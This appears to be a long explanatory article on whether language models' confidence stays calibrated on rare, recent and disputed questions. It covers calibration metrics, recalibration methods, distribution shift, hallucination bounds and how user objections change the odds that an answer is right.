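# Are language models still calibrated on unfamiliar, rare and recent questions, the ones users may dispute?

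## Confidence, calibration and the questions used to measure them

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to answer questions. When a user disputes an answer, the model should change it if the user is right, but not if the answer was already correct. A bare "no, that's wrong" isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The model can also use its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct.

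A model's confidence is a better guide to handling objections when it is well calibrated. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in an answer, and users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. If such answers are right 95% of the time, this one still has an 86% chance of being right after an objection, and the model should hold to it. If they are right only 60% of the time, the chance falls to 33%, and the model should back down or at least check.

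Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Most published calibration figures come from test questions much like the material developers used to build or tune the model. Users may well ask about something else, such as a village election or a law that changed last month.

### Where the confidence comes from

A model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives one kind of confidence, for which *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) has the formula

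$$\text{confidence} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

where $a_1 \dots a_L$ are the answer's tokens and $x$ is everything that precedes them. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.36. Long answers score low merely for being long, which is why Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean instead (0.6 in this example).

Token probabilities depend on the wording of an answer, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They avoided this problem by listing lettered options, so that each answer was a single token, and found that their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions in that format. Confidence in free-form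 answers is harder to measure. According to *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), raw token probabilities are often saturated, because training rewards a model for predicting the next token and not for estimating whether the finished answer is correct.

Another way to measure confidence is to have the model judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed the model a question and an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of the token "True", which they call P(True). This measure does not depend on wording in the same way, but models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, and P(True) was less well calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples.

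The remaining option is to ask the model how confident it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted models for a guess and the probability that it was correct. In a variant, the model chose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", and the researchers converted these to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. Stated confidence is often the only kind outsiders can get, since most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out. It is also coarse, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes stated confidences collapsing onto a handful of values.

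### Calibration and expected calibration error

Take ten answers, each of which the model gave with 80% confidence. If eight are right, the model is calibrated on those ten. If five are right, it is overconfident, and if all ten are right it is underconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the general condition as

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

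No finite test can check this for every value of $p$, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The worked example uses 100 invented answers in three bins.

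| Confidence range | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Difference | Difference × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 0.55 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.11, so confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points on average. About two thirds of the error comes from the most confident answers.

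The choice of bins is a convention. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of answers. ECEs from different papers are not strictly comparable, although changing the estimator mattered little compared with other choices in Kim and Kang's experiments.

ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. In the table, the lowest bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, and ECE counts all three as error. The overconfidence gap keeps the sign because it is mean confidence minus mean accuracy over the whole set. Here it is 0.81 − 0.74 = 0.07, which is smaller than the ECE because the underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the other two.

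The meaning of both figures depends on what the confidence refers to. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events that resolved after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.2 had a mean confidence of 80.1% and was right 65.3% of the time, a gap of 14.8 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap of 4.5 points. Yet Nel reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, or 39.5 points, which is far larger than its 14.8-point gap.

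The prompt is the likely explanation. Nel asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", but GPT-5.2 seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave. Only one of its 300 forecasts was below 50%. Yet it must have answered "no" quite often, since only 40% of the outcomes were "yes" and it was right on 65%. The "accuracy" column in Nel's calibration table averages about 40%, the share of "yes" outcomes, so a confident and correct "no" was scored as a large error. The gap is the more reliable of the two numbers.

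### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $x_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right (or the event happened) and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that if the true chance is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. This is smallest exactly when $p = q$, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

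A forecaster can earn a good Brier score for several reasons, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in 1973:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b(\text{acc}_b - \bar{x})^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the overall share of right answers. Uncertainty depends on how evenly right and wrong answers are mixed. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins, and a high value is good.

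Among answers that share one confidence, the mean squared error is the squared calibration gap plus the variance of the outcomes in that group. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) then uses the law of total variance to show that the average variance within groups equals the total variance (uncertainty) minus the variance between groups (resolution).

Assigning each answer in the table above its bin's mean confidence gives an uncertainty of 0.1924, a reliability of 0.0140 and a resolution of 0.0039, so the Brier score is 0.2025. A constant forecast of 74% would have scored 0.1924, a better (lower) score than the model's. A raw Brier score means little without that comparison, so *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compares each model with a constant forecast, which scored about 0.216 on the paper's prediction-market questions.

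### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Someone deciding whether to trust a disputed answer needs the model's confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers call this discrimination and usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Kadavath and colleagues describe AUROC as "indifferent to calibration", and a model can have a high AUROC but poor calibration, or the reverse.

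Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives 60% confidence every time. Its ECE and overconfidence gap are both zero because its confidence matches its accuracy. But its AUROC is 0.5 and its resolution is zero, because its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't help settle a dispute over a particular answer. Tian and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE.

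Suppose another model gives ten answers, five right with 98% confidence and five wrong with 92%. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But mean confidence is 95% and accuracy is 50%, so with all ten answers in one bin the ECE is 0.45. An engineer who knew the pattern could catch every error by rejecting answers below 95% confidence, but a user who sees "92%" will be misled, because every answer with that confidence is wrong.

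Resolution and AUROC measure overlapping but different things. Resolution ignores the direction of the relationship between forecasts and outcomes, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a forecaster who is always exactly wrong has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible reliability.

### Temperature scaling

The model with the 98% and 92% answers is easier to repair than the one that always says 60%, since rescaling its numbers would do. Guo and colleagues made the standard method for this popular. A model computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each option $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number $T$ first:

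$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two options score 3 and 0, the confidence in the first is 95% at temperature $T=1$ and 82% at $T=2$. The same option scores highest at both temperatures, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose $T$ to make the correct answers to a set of held-out questions as probable as possible.

Guo and colleagues tried temperature scaling because they had found large image and text classifiers of the time badly overconfident, unlike the smaller networks of a decade earlier. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, it cut a 110-layer network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53% to 1.26%. Kadavath and colleagues later found that a simple temperature adjustment also greatly improved the calibration of language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers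 people prefer.

The method assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training, tuning and test data all come from the same distribution. The 1.26% was measured on new photographs of the same kind, so it may not hold for photographs of another kind.

### The same answers under another measurement

Studies disagree about which source of confidence is best calibrated, and an experiment by Kim and Kang partly explains why. Across five open models and four question sets, they kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. Token confidence averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, and its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so which method looked better depended on the preceding text. Changing that text also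 switched which method had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

Another of their results bears directly on disputes. On questions that a model had got wrong, they supplied different answers and asked for a probability. The model's own wrong answer got slightly more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. A user who offers the correct answer can't count on the model rating it higher. (The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and nobody has shown the same for the largest ones.)

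Measured calibration can depend more on the questions than on the method used to get a model's confidence. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Tian and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 from stated confidence and 0.078 from the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. On TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions, the figures were 0.350 and 0.445. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but its ECE from stated confidence was about 15 times higher on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, which is a good reason to ask which questions were used to produce any calibration figure.

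### Unfamiliar questions and disputed ones

Distribution shift is a difference between the questions on which developers trained, tuned or tested a model and those it is later asked. Questions about rare facts are one case, since those facts seldom appear in the training text. Post-cutoff questions are another. Their correct answers depend on something that happened after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. On any of these questions the model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it doesn't know. Developers often make a model abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, but a threshold set under one prompt can fit another very badly, as Kim and Kang's two averages (0.149 and 0.732) show.

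In a toy case from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model gives the same confidence $q$ to every answer and is right a share $a$ of the time, so its ECE is $|a - q|$. At 90% confidence, a model that is right 85% of the time on familiar questions has an ECE of 0.05. If its accuracy falls to 60% on unfamiliar ones, its ECE rises to 0.30, even though its confidence is unchanged. Yang and colleagues treat this dependence on accuracy as a distortion when comparing two models, since the more accurate one gets a lower ECE for the same confidence. When one model faces two kinds of question, however, the higher ECE reflects a real failure, because the model's confidence should have fallen with its accuracy.

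How far one should trust a model's confidence in a dispute depends on how much calibration changes between familiar and unfamiliar questions, and on the share of disputes that involve unfamiliar ones. Suppose the overconfidence gap is 5 points on familiar questions and 25 on unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of all questions are unfamiliar, the overall gap is 7 points. If four tenths of disputed questions are unfamiliar, the gap among disputed answers is 13 points, assuming users object to right and wrong answers equally often within each kind. They presumably object more often to wrong ones, which would widen the gap.

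## Why calibration on one set of questions need not hold on another

### Calibration as an average

The gaps of 7 and 13 points in that last example belong to one model, which behaves the same way throughout. Only the share of unfamiliar questions differs. In general, the overconfidence gap on a set of questions is a weighted sum over the kinds of question in it:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_g w_g\,(\text{conf}_g - \text{acc}_g)$$

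Here $w_g$ is the share of questions of kind $g$, and $\text{conf}_g$ and $\text{acc}_g$ are the model's mean confidence and accuracy on that kind. The choice of test questions sets the weights, and the questions users ask will have different weights.

The weights can hide a large error completely. Suppose that a model is slightly underconfident on common questions and badly overconfident on unfamiliar ones:

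| | Common questions | Unfamiliar questions | 90/10 mix | 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Overconfidence gap | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.12 |
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.054 | 0.15 |

In the 90/10 mix the gap is zero, because 3 points of underconfidence on 90% of the questions cancel 27 points of overconfidence on the other 10%. The ECE is only 0.054, and half of it comes from that 10%. In the 50/50 mix the gap is 0.12 and the ECE is 0.15.

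The ECE row adds up in the same way as the gap (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.054) only because each kind of question has its own confidence level and therefore its own bin. Errors of opposite sign cancel if they share a bin. If the model also gave 0.90 to the unfamiliar questions, with an accuracy of 0.63, its gap on them would still be 0.27. But the 90/10 mix would then have a single bin with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.90, so its ECE would be zero. With the same bins throughout, the ECE of a mix can never be higher than the weighted average of the separate ECEs, and it can be much lower.

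The second version of the model is also harder to recalibrate. An engineer can correct the first by mapping 0.90 to 0.93 and 0.80 to 0.53, but every answer from the second has a confidence of 0.90, so no adjustment to that number can separate common questions from unfamiliar ones. The resulting error is called the grouping loss, the part of the Brier score that comes from differences in accuracy among answers with the same confidence. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) gives an example in which ordinary recalibration improved the Brier score while the grouping loss rose by a fifth. The paper also sorts questions into groups by the model's internal representation of them and corrects each group separately, which removed the grouping loss in that example. This method requires labelled questions from each group.

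Real models show the pattern that the weighted sum predicts. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics and six of them on factual question sets. Average ECE was 0.102 on mathematics and 0.293 on factual questions for confidence from token probabilities, and 0.135 and 0.401 for stated confidence. Both errors rose as accuracy fell across the 36 pairings of model and question set. This fits models that are nearly always confident, which look calibrated on question sets where they are nearly always right.

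### Changed questions and changed answers

So far only the mix has changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift: people ask different questions, but each question keeps its correct answer. The other possibility is that the answer itself changes, as when a town elects a new mayor. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) separates the two by splitting the change in a model's average loss into two steps:

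$$L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{mid}} - L_{\text{old}})}_{\text{different questions}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{mid}})}_{\text{different answers}}$$

$L_{\text{old}}$ is the average loss on the old questions and $L_{\text{new}}$ the average loss on the new ones. $L_{\text{mid}}$ is the average loss the model would have on the new questions if the old answers still held. The loss can be any measure of performance. If it is confidence minus correctness, the formula describes the overconfidence gap.

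In the table above, moving from the 90/10 mix to the 50/50 mix raises the gap from 0 to 12 points, all from the first term. If a tenth of the model's right answers to common questions have also gone out of date, its accuracy on those questions falls from 0.93 to about 0.84, while its confidence stays at 0.90. This adds 4.7 points through the second term, bringing the gap to 16.7 points.

The standard correction for covariate shift is to weight each answer in the old test by $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, the ratio of how often its kind of question occurs in the new setting to how often it occurred in the old one. If the mix of common and unfamiliar questions moves from 90/10 to 50/50, a common question gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and an unfamiliar one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The reweighted gap is 0.9 × 0.56 × (−0.03) + 0.1 × 5 × 0.27 = 0.12, which is the correct figure, obtained without grading any new answers.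 The estimate is less precise, however. If the old test had 1,000 questions, the 100 unfamiliar ones now carry half the weight, and the estimate is about as reliable as one from 360 equally weighted questions.

The method fails when the old test contains no questions of the kind that users now ask, because $p_0(x)$ is then zero and the ratio is undefined. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) likewise notes that the relation between inputs and correct answers can be compared across two datasets only on inputs that occur in both, and that developers may have to collect fresh labels for new inputs. Reweighting also cannot correct for changed answers, because it only multiplies old grades by new weights.

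Post-cutoff questions can fail in both ways. "Who is the prime minister?" is an old question that may have a new answer, whereas a question about last month's storm has no counterpart in an older test set. (A question about a rare fact is easier in principle. Its answer is usually stable, so a test with enough rare facts in it could be reweighted.)

Even when old and new questions look comparable, someone has to decide what makes two questions alike, which is difficult in practice. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried a version of reweighting on medical questions with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The model answered 72.2% of US licensing exam questions correctly, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.781. On specialist questions with ten options, it answered 14.8% correctly and the AUROC was 0.506, about chance. They then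 trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and used its output to adjust the confidence scores. This gave an AUROC of 0.503 on the specialist questions, and the best of their five corrections reached 0.507.

This did not test the textbook method, which estimates an average and leaves individual scores alone, but it does show a limitation of density ratios. The classifier easily distinguished specialist questions from the others, but it rated them all about equally different, so its weights carried no information about which ones the model would get right. The near-chance result is also somewhat noisy, since the same confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.391 on a sample of 200 specialist questions. She and her colleagues call these AUROCs "calibration", but they measure discrimination, and neither reweighting nor temperature scaling can restore missing discrimination.

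### What nobody can know without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that a model's calibration on new questions cannot, in general, be computed from the data a developer usually has, which are graded answers from an old test and a log of the model's answers and confidence on the new questions. The accuracy of an arbitrary model on new questions can be determined from old labelled data and new unlabelled questions if and only if an assumption about the shift from old to new questions leaves only one possible relationship between the new questions and their correct answers.

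Two worlds could have the same old test and the same new questions, but different correct answers to the new questions. The model would give the same answers with the same confidence in both, so the developer would see identical data. Its accuracy on the new questions would differ, so no calculation on that data could give the right accuracy in both worlds. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so the developer couldn't calculate it either, even though they can see mean confidence.

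Garg and colleagues also showed that two reasonable assumptions about what has changed can give different accuracy estimates from the same data. Their example uses bell curves, but an invented one about claims shows the same thing. Suppose a model marks every claim that cites a source as true and every other claim as false. In the old test, half the claims were true, and 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones cited a source, so the model was right 75% of the time. In a new batch, 80% of claims cite a source. Under covariate shift, claims with and without a source are each as likely to be true as before, and accuracy is 72.5%. Under label shift, true claims have become more common, but true and false claims are each as likely to cite a source as before, and accuracy is 84%. A model that is always 75% confident is overconfident by 2.5 points in the first case and underconfident by 9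 points in the second.

Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption, and its usefulness depends on how often that assumption holds. Garg and colleagues propose a method that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old answers above it equals the old accuracy, then predicts the new accuracy from the share of new answers above the same threshold. They compared it with simpler estimates, including one that uses mean confidence, after temperature scaling on the old data, as the predicted accuracy. The error of that estimate is the size of the overconfidence gap. On four collections of photographs, it averaged 10 to 16 points when the photographs were degraded or came from another source but showed the same kinds of object as in training, and 22 to 30 points when the classes included kinds of object absent from training. The threshold method's errors were smaller, at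 4 to 10 points and 7 to 18 points respectively. These were image classifiers, so the figures suggest the direction of the effect in language models but not its size.

For language models, a popular assumption is that a model is likely to be right when it gives the same answer repeatedly. Zollo and colleagues built a recalibration method on this. For each practice question they sampled two answers, noted whether they agreed, and fitted a rising step function from the model's confidence to the rate of agreement. With enough practice questions the result is provably calibrated to agreement. The error relative to correctness can still be as large as

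$$|E[S\mid C]-C| + |E[Z-S\mid C]|$$

where $C$ is the adjusted confidence, $S$ the rate at which a fresh answer would agree, and $Z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. More practice questions shrink the first term. Only labels can reveal the second, which is large when a model repeats the same mistake.

The guarantee also requires practice questions from the same distribution as the test, and Zollo and colleagues measured the effect of breaking this condition. When they applied the method to token probabilities and practised and tested on the same mathematics set, the average ECE was 0.045. When they practised on one mathematics set and tested on another, it was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the unadjusted token probabilities. On factual question sets, practising on a different set still helped, cutting the ECE from 0.290 to 0.180, but practising on the same set cut it to 0.094.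 A recalibration that works well on one test can therefore lose nearly half its benefit on another, or make calibration worse, even when both tests are on the same subject.

### Facts that appear once

None of this explains why a model would do badly on unfamiliar questions. One argument shows that a model must make mistakes about some facts, however good its training text. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech first made this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved a lower bound on how often a model generates plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations.

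An arbitrary fact is one that nobody can infer from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Systematic facts, such as 17 < 252,395, follow from rules that a model could learn.

The argument begins with an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Given a large sample of statements of arbitrary facts, the probability that the next statement contains a new fact is about equal to the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. This is because a statement removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next one to arrive, and its fact is new to the rest of the sample exactly when it appears nowhere else.

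Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. Then about a fifth of future birthday statements will be about birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text faithfully has to produce such statements at about the same rate. But it cannot tell which date is right for each person, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. So nearly all of these statements will be false, and they will make up about a fifth of the model's birthday statements.

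Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where err is the model's error rate, sr is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears once with an answer, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. The corrections matter. With sr at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, the guaranteed error rate on birthdays is 7.7% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million. The 2023 version gives no guarantee for birthdays at all, since one of its corrections is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, or 0.82. It needs facts with far more ways to be wrong, such as citations.

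The bound rests on strong assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors, and its documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
- Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact (in the 2023 version).
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- The statements missing from the training text are all equally likely to be true, or nearly so. For questions, the correct answer is a uniformly random choice among the possible ones.

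If the training text contains errors, matters get worse because models copy them. Dropping the last assumption can help, since someone who eats at the same place every day is predictable. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version of the bound with a weaker regularity assumption becomes uninformative once the training text is large relative to the number of unseen statements.

Experiments support the direction of Kalai and Vempala's result more than its numbers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns showed hallucination varying with the novelty of the training set as Kalai and Vempala predicted. The simulation paper itself, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), addresses only the qualitative relation between facts seen once, miscalibration and hallucination.

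The bound applies separately to each type of fact, so a model's error rate should vary with the subject. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what and where appear only once. Published articles usually turn up several times, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, so the bound doesn't imply that a model will invent them, except perhaps ones from the last day or so. Models do invent references, so the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity. Facts that are very recent at the training cutoff resemble rare ones, because few people have had time to repeat them.

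The bound predicts errors, not overconfidence. A model asked for a stranger's birthday could name a date with 1/365 confidence and be perfectly calibrated, though it would be wrong 99.7% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that a learner with $\delta = 0$ can reach an error rate of roughly sr, so a calibrated model can come very close to the bound. In the formula, miscalibration even lowers the guaranteed number of errors, and a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors.

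$\delta$ compares the share of the model's own output with the share of the training text that the model rates above a single probability threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that this is a weaker measure of calibration than ECE. A small $\delta$ after basic training therefore does not guarantee that the model's stated confidence is calibrated, which is what matters in a dispute.

The argument helps to explain why accuracy on unfamiliar questions is 0.53 in the table at the start of this section, but not why confidence is still 0.80. For that, Kalai and colleagues look to the later stages of training and the tests developers use to judge their models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating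 a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Current scoring encourages models to answer when they should abstain, which could plausibly make them overconfident on unfamiliar questions. But Kalai and colleagues prove only that the scoring favors guessing, so whether a given model is overconfident has to be measured.

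### What an objection does to the average

Even a model with perfect calibration on every kind of question will look overconfident among disputed answers if users are any good at spotting mistakes. Say that a share $a$ of its answers is right, that users dispute right answers at some rate $r$, and that they dispute wrong ones $k$ times as often. Out of $N$ answers, they dispute $aNr$ right ones and $(1-a)Nkr$ wrong ones. The rate cancels, and accuracy among disputed answers is

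$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)k}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $k = 2$, the formula gives 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. If the model gave each of those answers 80% confidence, it was calibrated overall but overconfident by 13 points on the disputed ones. The same formula gave the 86% and 33% in the earlier example of a user who objects.

| Accuracy before the objection | After, if $k=2$ | After, if $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
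| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The drop is largest for answers in the middle of the range. For $k=2$, it peaks at 17 points, when accuracy is about 0.59.

The effect of disputes adds to the effect of the mix. In the 90/10 mix from the first table, the overall gap was zero. If wrong answers are twice as likely to be disputed as correct ones for both kinds of question ($k = 2$), unfamiliar questions make up 10% of all questions but 13% of disputed ones, because more of the answers to them are wrong. Mean confidence among disputed answers is 0.887 and accuracy is 0.802, so the gap is 8.5 points. In the 50/50 mix, the gap is 12 points across all answers and 27 points among disputed ones.

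Reweighting by type of question cannot remove this gap, because whether users object depends partly on whether the answer is right. But if the confidence was calibrated for that type of question before the objection, anyone who knows $k$ can correct it exactly by dividing the odds that the answer is right by $k$. When $k=2$, odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1. Confidence on the unfamiliar questions in the table was not calibrated, so the same correction would turn 0.80 into 0.67, while the true figure after an objection is 0.36.

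Users need not dispute wrong answers twice as often as right ones ($k = 2$), or even more often ($k > 1$). On a subject they know poorly, they may object to right and wrong answers about equally often, so an objection carries little or no information about whether the answer is right. Where a misconception is common, they may object mostly to right answers. With $k = 0.5$, a model that is right 80% of the time is right on 89% of the answers that users dispute.

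## Experiments that change the questions on purpose

The gap between common and unfamiliar questions in the last section was a made-up example. To find real gaps, researchers measure a model's calibration on one set of questions, change the questions and measure again. They keep the model fixed because training alone can change calibration. Xie, Tang and colleagues (*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, 2026) tracked two image classifiers and the language model Llama 3 8B during training. In all three, the expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out data of the familiar kind reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy barely improved.

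### Blurred photographs and scrambled advertisements

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers normally and then degraded the test data step by step. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as Gaussian blur, to photographs at five strengths each. These distortions change the inputs but not the correct answers, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. They also used 37 million online advertising records, where the task was to predict whether a user would click. They replaced entries in these records with random ones, raising the probability of replacement from test to test.

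They compared several sources of confidence. The simplest was the classifier's raw probability. Temperature scaling adjusts that probability with a single number fitted on clean data. Dropout averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The table gives the ECE across the degraded versions of each test set. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

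| Method | CIFAR-10 photographs: median | Upper quartile | ImageNet photographs: median | Upper quartile | Advertising: median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

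Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and mildly distorted photographs, and on average it still did better than raw probability on the rest. But its ECE was at least 18 points on a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets. On the advertising data, its ECE and Brier score were both worse (higher) than with no adjustment.

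A temperature fitted to one kind of input can be wrong for another. In the earlier example, two options scored 3 and 0, and a temperature of 2 lowered the confidence from 95% to 82%. Suppose that 82% matches the classifier's accuracy on clean photographs. On blurred photographs, the scores may still be 3 apart while accuracy falls to 60%. The right temperature would then be 7.4, but an engineer would need labelled blurred photographs to find it.

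Ensembles held up best on the photographs, presumably because their networks give more varied answers when a picture is distorted, which lowers the averaged confidence. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help at medium and strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage does not seem to come from having more parameters.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested classifiers on inputs for which no available answer was right. They trained a text classifier on messages from ten newsgroups and gave it messages from ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the new messages, and temperature scaling made little difference. They also trained a classifier on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on a mix that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made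 with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Pretrained models and chat models

The networks in those experiments learned their task mostly from scratch. Models that first trained on a large general dataset did better, at least for a while. Shrey Desai and Greg Durrett's 2020 paper *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* tested two such language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on inference between sentences, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning. Each task had a familiar set of questions and a harder set from another source. The pretrained models were well calibrated on the familiar sets, and on the harder ones their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of older models. Temperature scaling helped further on familiar questions, but label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct answer slightly below 100%, helped more on unfamiliar ones.

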